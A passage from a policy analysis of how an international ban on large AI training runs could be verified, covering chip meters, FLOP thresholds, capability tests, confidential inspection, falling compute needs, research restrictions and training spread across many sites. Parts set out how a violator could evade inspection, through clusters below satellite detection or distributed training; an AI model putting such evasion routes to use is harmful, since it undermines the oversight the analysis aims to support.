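Nobody has built either design and tested it against physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years until enough chips have the mechanism. A program that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. The concentration of chipmaking makes it possible to impose such designs on the whole industry, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until between 2032 and 2036.

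Ansari recommends meters that show evidence of tampering, as an IAEA seal does, rather than unbreakable ones. A government laboratory can open a chip and rewire it, but it is implausible that one would do this to thousands of chips, and inspectors could open a few at random to look for damage. A flaw that somebody hid in the design at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

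### The most useful methods are the least ready

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. Domestic regulators can use customer records and licenses because they have legal power over the companies. Rival governments need evidence they can trust even if the other government is cheating. Most methods that might supply it, including meters on chips and proof of training, still require research, though physical inspection does not. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and secret programs may be further along.

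*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful about what research could achieve. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six. But the three technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. The three that rely on people need much less preparation, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

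This optimism also applies only to large violations. The report covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, whereas 290 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Hundreds of people might know about a secret project using thousands of chips, but one using 290 might need only a few dozen people and so have far fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Where to set the limit

Proposed bans start at thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest, 10^24, and would also monitor clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) give 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that proposals often cite, but do not commit to one number. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) would set the cap at 10^27.

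Existing laws use similar numbers to decide who must report. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, so its provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report critical incidents. The last column of the table gives each threshold as a share of what 20,000 H100s can do in a year, which shows roughly how precise such a cluster's accounts would have to be.

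| Source | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Share of a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Monitoring and prior approval | 0.004% |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23, for further training of older models | Ban | 0.04% |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban | 0.4% |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, cited as a common figure | Closer scrutiny or a pause | 4% |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Risk assessment and incident reports | 4% |
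| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety disclosures and incident reports | 40% |
| Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Ban | 400% |

The strictest proposal would ban models trained with a tenth of the computation at which the EU requires extra paperwork. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable. Some existing models already exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in mid-2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

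A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to verify, but it would leave almost every existing model legal. The choice is largely between a limit that outsiders can check and one that leaves a margin for error about what is dangerous. A reporting law can avoid this choice because if a company underestimates its training compute by half, the regulator may miss one report, which it can request later.

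Any limit also needs rules for counting computation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, whereas the speed used above gives five. Their figure is lower because they assume somewhat better use of the hardware and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded their treaty's limit, so the treaty would cap any further training of those models at 10^23 FLOP.

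### Measuring capability instead

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is what governments fear. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, uses a capability test. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also includes AI that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. The summary gives no figure in FLOP. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

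This definition describes the danger much better than a count of operations does, but a developer would struggle to know in advance whether a project was legal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. An American agency with access to the model could settle such disputes case by case, but two rival governments would probably argue about them indefinitely.

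On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models' capabilities by perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before passing each one, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

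Developers usually record the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's own private code at about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when this loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

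Perplexity has two advantages over FLOP as a measure. A developer can track it throughout the first and largest stage of training and stop at an agreed value. It also falls when training methods improve, so a perplexity limit would not go out of date the way a FLOP limit does.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to The Rupture Brief, one of his objections was that each company measures loss on its own code, so the results are not comparable. Outside evaluators could fix that with a shared secret test. His more damaging objection is that a cap on this first stage would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan thinks this "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, so a perplexity limit would have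 treated them the same, even though Anthropic's internal capability index gives them 127 and 142.5.

A cap would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are, for example by measuring perplexity on text that is hard to predict. A government could also train a model in secret, and no capability test can detect a hidden model, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips.

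Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a sensible way to combine compute limits with capability tests. Compute would trigger a pause, because inspectors can measure it before a dangerous model exists and because tests look only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. If tests showed that a model had reached a known level of performance with less compute than before, the compute threshold would fall.

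### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Better verification may also make governments less willing to sign. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected country. Often no level of access meets both conditions, because the information that proves compliance would also help an enemy attack. They find that this problem undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

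Daley (August 2026) applies the argument to AI, using the nuclear test ban negotiations as an example. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The Americans feared that three would miss secret underground tests, and the Soviets regarded inspections as a cover for spying. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 left underground tests legal. It banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. An AI treaty could easily end the same way, with a ban on runs too large to hide and no agreement on smaller ones.

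The trade-off may be even worse for AI. An inspector at a Soviet test site could not have taken the bomb, but the weights of a frontier model fit on a portable drive. The data center might also hold military plans or millions of people's private messages. Even a list of sites is sensitive, because the country that owns the chips would see it as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips in declared facilities partly because these are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement.

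Researchers working on confidential verification reply that inspectors don't need to see the underlying information to check a declaration. The traffic records and saved weights could stay encrypted in the owner's data center. A small computer that both sides had examined and secured would re-run the samples the inspectors picked and report only whether the results matched the declaration. Scher and colleagues would also forbid inspectors from taking any data or storage devices out of the building.

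Each government would suspect the other of hiding a back door in the monitoring equipment, particularly in the processors, which are too complex to inspect fully. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The design is still only schematic, and other methods would have to analyze the traffic it captured.

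Existing technology for keeping data secret inside a processor has a poor record. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's version, called SGX. Even a simple power sensor carries some risk, because attackers can sometimes work out protected data from precise measurements of a processor's power use. A sensor meant for verification could be used for espionage unless its designers limited how much detail it recorded.

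If these methods mature, they could protect the contents of a data center quite well, but they would not conceal its location. Governments would still want to exempt their most secret sites. Scher and colleagues allow for less foreign access and more automatic monitoring at military and intelligence facilities, though a government would be most likely to cheat there.

Until then, governments could accept cruder checks that reveal little. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors spent years at the gates of each other's missile plants. They could weigh the vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them, but they could not go inside. This was enough because a banned missile is too big to leave in a small truck. Limits on network cables work in a similar way, because an inspector can confirm that a link is too slow for ordinary training without reading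 the data it carries.

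## How falling compute needs weaken the control

A ban could fail even if inspectors accounted for every AI chip in the world, because the compute needed to train a model to any given capability keeps falling. Researchers find better methods and better data, so a training run that uses the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. A compute limit that rules out every dangerous model when governments sign a treaty may allow one a few years later. How long that takes depends on the pace of improvement, which estimates put at anywhere from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

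### Why the frontier gets more expensive and everything behind it cheaper

Hardware improves fairly slowly. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that transistor density on chips doubles about every two years, amounts to a 32-fold gain over ten years, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That is about 1.4-fold a year, roughly the rate at which computing capacity per megawatt has grown at the largest AI sites. Better chips let a violator buy more operations for the same money and run more of them in a building below the detection floor, but they don't weaken a limit stated in FLOP, because they don't change the number of operations it takes to train a model.

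Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better methods and data. Unlike cheaper hardware, it does weaken a limit in FLOP. Analysts often describe it with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP gives a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10^25.

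Leading developers have spent more despite these savings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by Josephson (2025) in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, says a more intelligent system is so valuable that companies put all their efficiency gains into training smarter models, limited only by their finances.

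Reaching the frontier can become more expensive while reaching any fixed capability becomes cheaper. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer matching last year's best model would need only a third of last year's compute and, with hardware 1.4 times cheaper, less than a quarter of the money. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a lower estimate for the frontier. It multiplies a 3-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by two other factors, 1.5 and 2.5, and rounds the result down to 10-fold.

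Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found both patterns in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute behind the best-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. At 5-fold a year, compute would have grown about 50-fold in that time, so the 5,000-fold figure probably depends heavily on which models were in the data. At the low end, the compute that major developers needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold.

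Prices for using models follow the same pattern. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After accounting for competition and cheaper hardware, they attribute a fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. But the cost of running the same benchmarks on new models stayed flat or rose, because the new models were larger and reasoned for longer.

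A ban is meant to keep a particular level of capability out of reach, so it weakens as the compute needed to reach that level falls. Rising spending at the frontier has almost the opposite effect, since bigger training runs need bigger sites, which are easier to find. A ban would also stop that growth. But frontier spending determines when the danger begins, because someone has to reach a capability for the first time before anyone can reach it with little compute, and the first model shows everyone else that it can be done. If a treaty came into force before any dangerous model existed, a violator would have to discover alone and in secret that one could be built.

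### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the best-known example of a cheap model near the frontier, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. It matched or beat leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Only the weights in use count toward the training compute:

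6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges Llama's performance to be comparable or worse.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training the model took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many people took this as the cost of developing the model, but the report says that it excludes earlier research and experiments on methods and data. The figure is also based on a notional rent, not the price of the chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and buying that many chips at the 2025 price of H100s, roughly $31,000 each, would have cost over $60 million.

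A developer who has to discover the methods must pay for failed experiments as well as the final training run. DeepSeek described its methods publicly, so a later developer could skip much of that work. Treaty inspectors should worry more about this later developer, for whom the $5.6 million in rented computing for the final run is not a very misleading estimate of the total cost.

The size of the cluster is more worrying than the price. DeepSeek trained a model close to the frontier of late 2024 on 2,048 H800s. At 1 to 1.3 kilowatts per chip, they would draw 2 to 3 megawatts, well below the roughly 10 megawatts that outsiders can reliably detect, so satellites would probably have missed them.

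Chips still mattered to DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Josephson adds that the most valuable techniques in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale. The comparison with Llama is also a poor guide to the general pace of progress. An elevenfold saving in five months would mean more than 300-fold a year if that pace were typical. More likely, Meta's model was inefficient for its time.

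### What researchers have estimated

Most estimates of algorithmic progress compare released models, using each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. One approach fits a statistical model to all the data at once. The other picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draws a line through them.

The standard estimate of how fast compute needs fall was published in 2024 by Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold drop each year, which most people round to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and predates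 the reasoning models that have driven much of the progress since.

Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, got much higher estimates from models released between 2023 and 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) fits a separate trend to each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median trend, and about 60-fold on an average of the trends that Scher weighted by judgment. Individual trends ranged from 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

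A commenter objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. When Scher removed both, the average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but pointed out that two models out of dozens should not shift the average so much. The average's sensitivity to those two models is a good reason to prefer the median. The disagreement was modest, because the commenter forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the following year.

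In February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in a newsletter for Epoch AI. His best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 10-fold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

Two groups avoided some of the guesswork by training their own models, and both found slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate pretraining progress at 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. (Others still quote the 2.23-fold figure from an earlier version of their paper.) Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the published training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in a series of small models. They found that recipes and data together improved only 1.57-fold a year.

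### Why the numbers are so far apart

Data on how fast compute needs fall is limited. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and benchmarks go out of date within a few years, so a trend line may be fitted to only two or three models. Ho gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through those two models would show compute needs falling by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year.

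Statistical models avoid such absurdities but rely on strong assumptions. The 2024 study treated every developer as equally efficient at any given date. According to Ho, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated. The assumption is false, since Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, and that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold.

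The studies also measure different things. Scher measures how fast developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because latecomers know the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of earlier models. For existing capabilities, regulators enforcing a ban should plan for the catch-up rate. Newer models may also look more efficient than they are, because developers tune them to the benchmarks or let them reason for longer before answering. Longer reasoning moves some of the computing from training to inference, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

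Better data seems to explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a rate of 10-fold a year would make it about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that design differences can account for that, since the two models are fairly similar. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025 better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better training recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gains would give 44-fold, but the combined gain was only about 15-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap for design changes, whose separate gains implied a 21.7-fold improvement but which gave 7.9-fold when combined. Anyone who multiplies together a list of published improvements will therefore probably overestimate progress.

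The importance of data weakens hardware control, because a well-filtered dataset is a file that anybody can copy. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model can absorb a lot of low-quality text. If so, filtering disproportionately benefits the small training runs that inspectors are most likely to miss. However, they tested only tiny models, trained with at most 10^19 FLOP, and did not test synthetic data.

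### Gains that appear only at large scale

Many improvements cut compute needs by a larger factor in large training runs than in small ones, which is the most encouraging finding for supporters of hardware control. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. For the same result, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute in very small runs and about one twenty-ninth in somewhat larger ones. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage.

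A better rule for dividing compute between more weights and more text added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. These two changes account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. All the other changes they examined produced a combined 2.6-fold gain. For someone limited to 10^16 FLOP, progress in algorithms over the whole period might have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from ten years of Moore's law.

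Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from using more compute. Researchers made a few big discoveries, and each became more valuable as developers trained larger models. If a treaty froze the size of training runs, this source of progress would stop. New methods would also help large runs more than small ones, so each further reduction in the compute needed for a dangerous capability would tend to be harder than the last.

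Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly estimates, using the earlier version of the Gundlach paper, that efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) for developers whose compute kept growing and about every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) for someone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the slower gain came from the transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training would weaken less than its designers expected and that restrictions on research would be less necessary.

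This argument deserves only some weight. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained for their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated over several orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023. They also had to leave out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 75 times the budget at which they calculated the 352-fold advantage, so a developer who obeyed the limit could have used everything they measured. A cap set today would block only improvements that need runs above the cap, and nobody knows how many of these remain.

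### How long a limit might last

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. The number is only an illustration. If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, then:

years until a violator can reach it = log(compute needed today ÷ compute the violator has) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

The table applies this formula to three violators. The first has a hidden site at the detection floor of about 10 megawatts, which can do 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The second stays just within the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The third runs 16 H100s, the most the treaty would leave unmonitored, for a year to get about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

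| Yearly improvement | Hidden site at the detection floor | Run at the draft treaty's limit | 16 H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.6 years | 8.4 years | 10.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters more here than any choice the negotiators could make. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP holds for more than five years, long enough to build institutions and perhaps to agree on something better. If it falls 60-fold a year, the limit would fail before many governments could ratify the treaty. Under the 10^27 FLOP limit that Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues prefer, a model with this capability would be legal from the first day.

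The table assumes that progress continues at today's pace after the treaty takes effect, that it is equally fast at every scale, and that violators know the latest methods. The first two assumptions are probably pessimistic. A ban would drive away much of the money that now pays for AI research, and improvements that work best in large runs would do less for small ones. But the table leaves out improvements in hardware. If the computing capacity of a 10-megawatt site grows 1.4-fold a year, the 2.4 years in the first column shrink to 1.8.

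Governments could respond by lowering the limits as methods improve. Scher and colleagues point out that if compute needs fall 3-fold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor would shrink at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years, or in little more than one year if compute needs fall 10-fold a year. After that, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

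### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research that would help violators evade inspection. They would exempt work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

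Scher and colleagues argue that sudden efficiency gains and new approaches to AI could also weaken the control. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. Governments could foresee a steady decline and adjust their limits, but a jump like this might come with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might also need far less compute, and a treaty built around large clusters would offer little protection against it.

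This remedy would require inspectors to police ideas, which brings back the intangibility objection. It is also hard to say where forbidden research would begin. An engineer trying to run a customer service model with less compute may find a technique that reduces the compute needed for training too. If Patel and Han are right that better data has mattered more than better recipes, the ban would have to cover filtering web pages, which is routine work at many companies that have no interest in superintelligence.

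Verifying such a ban between rival governments would be harder still. Barnett expects that a state unwilling to open its military data centers would be just as unwilling to open a classified research program. Even if a state had no such program, other governments would still need to make sure of that. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

One answer is to monitor researchers instead of ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this research. Fifty interviewers who each saw four people a week could speak to 10,000 researchers in a year. A government would also struggle to recruit many leading scientists for a secret project without anyone noticing that they had stopped publishing or changed jobs. But interviewers would learn only what researchers were willing to say, and the number of researchers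 would grow if universities kept teaching machine learning. Monitoring researchers is more promising for catching large secret projects than for stopping a few people working quietly.

Another answer is that limits on hardware would also slow the research, because it needs chips too. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Josephson's team tested several techniques on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. After reviewing earlier work, the team credits the transformer and related advances with 10- to 50-fold gains at large scale. Josephson expects hardware controls to hinder the discovery of such major advances but not to stop smaller improvements.

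Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is much less hopeful. He cataloged 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware needed to develop each one. Half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s each, which is half the number the draft treaty would let anyone own without monitoring.

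These findings conflict less than they seem to, because half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress. If a few discoveries matter far more than the rest, what matters most is whether researchers could make those few with little hardware. The transformer is a discouraging example, because its advantage over the LSTM was already about 8-fold in the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues compared, a difference that is hard to overlook. A cap on compute would have reduced the transformer's benefit, but researchers with small compute budgets could still have discovered it.

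Even imperfect restrictions on research would be useful. If they slowed progress from 10-fold to 3-fold a year, the draft treaty's limit in the example would last 5.7 years instead of 2.7, although researchers would still publish improvements or share them secretly. Such restrictions would probably work only alongside a cap on compute. Forethought considers a policy in which governments restrict research but let training runs grow to 10^32 FLOP by 2035, and expects it to fail because, at that scale, a method's value would be obvious even to a team that implemented it badly.

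### When AI systems do the research

Limits on human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research instead. The evidence on how close AI systems are to doing so is mixed. The evaluation group METR (2026) tried AI agents on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Each further 1 percent improvement in the contest costs roughly $2,500 in human labor. METR spent more than $10,000 on preliminary runs with agents and got limited returns. A month later, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reported that finding software vulnerabilities and proving mathematical results had clearly sped up, while public records of algorithmic optimization showed no appreciable acceleration. METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle". Both results predate the models that came out in the autumn of 2026, and public records don't cover what the leading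 companies do internally.

Full automation of research could make every row of the table too optimistic. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent the most extreme outcomes, but still gives about a 15 percent chance that automated research would yield five orders of magnitude of progress in a year. In the example, this would reduce the compute needed for the dangerous capability to 5 × 10^21 FLOP. The draft treaty would not even require developers to report a run of that size.

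Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research run on chips, so inspectors could in principle watch for them in the data centers they already monitor. But inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, and distinguish a model improving a training algorithm from one writing ordinary software. Barnett considers restrictions on inference substantially harder to enforce than restrictions on training. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone builds systems that could automate the research, because such systems could speed up progress in algorithms enough to make up for the limits on hardware.

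## Training one model across many sites

Satellites can find AI data centers because frontier training has so far needed tens of thousands of chips close together. Distributed training, in which developers train one model across several sites, could end that need. A banned training run would still need at least as many chips, but no single building would have to be large enough to attract attention.

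### Why the chips usually sit together

The simplest way to share training among many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of a large batch of text. From its part, each group computes a gradient, which is a set of corrections to the model's weights. The groups average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical. A large run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times, and no group can start the next cycle until the slowest has finished.

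A frontier model is also too big for the memory of one chip, so developers divide each copy among many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another during every cycle. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that developers base this division more on the speed of the connections than on computing power. Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and chips in different servers tens of gigabytes. An internet connection of a few hundred megabits a second is about a thousand times slower than the links between servers.

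Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over typical home internet connections would take around 5,000 years. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, exchanging one gradient for the model's 671 billion weights would take about eight days, and the run would need some 235,000 exchanges.

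### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which lets sites work alone most of the time. All the sites begin with the same weights. Each trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 100 or 500. The sites then compare where they ended with where they began:

shared update = average over all sites of (weights after the solo steps − weights before them)

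They apply this update to the starting weights, adding some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site starts the next round from the result. Sites that do this every 500 steps send 1/500 as much data as sites that exchange gradients at every step. Epoch AI reports that the inventors found only a small loss of quality even at that interval.

Later methods cut the traffic further or reduce the delay it causes. Streaming DiLoCo sends one portion of the weights at a time while training continues. Other methods round off the numbers in each update, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that removes the need for sites to wait for one another. A central program merges the updates from whichever sites have sent them, and slower sites catch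 up later. Models trained this way performed about as well as those trained the standard way.

Google has an ordinary commercial reason to work on training across many sites, because chips fail and in standard training one failure can stop a whole cluster. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Google researchers simulated a run on 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. A conventional run that could continue on fewer chips after a failure did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a run divided into 16 independent groups of chips.

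The main drawback of low-communication training is that the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, so averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so the run needs about 1.5 times as much compute for the same quality. If this penalty kept growing at the same rate, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one site. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and it extrapolates far beyond the handful of sites behind the trend.

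### Several huge data centers with one owner

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain that policy debates often confuse a single organization linking several large data centers with a community pooling its hardware over the internet. They suggest reserving "distributed" for the first and "decentralised" for the second, although many writers use the terms interchangeably. The difference matters for a ban because linked data centers are huge and have a known owner, while a pool of small sites may have dozens of owners and no building large enough to stand out in photographs.

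Companies link data centers mainly because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither has published the distances between its sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster of 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber-optic cable would connect them. In about 100 days, the cluster could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 50 times the size projected for the largest runs of late 2026.

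The design uses ordinary data parallelism, in which the sites exchange data at every update, so the exchange has to be fast. The imagined model would learn from 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, or about 1.8 million updates. For training to finish in 100 days, each update can take no more than 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, which would add only five days to training even in the worst case. Light takes 24 milliseconds of that to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Sending the data in the remaining time requires links of 6 petabits a second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

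The network's fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centers and another $150 billion for the servers inside them. The network would therefore add less than 1 percent to the cost of construction.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get the power, and to link sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts. Long links add another possible point of failure, and every site needs its own permits. A future training method might also need to send more data between sites than the cables could carry.

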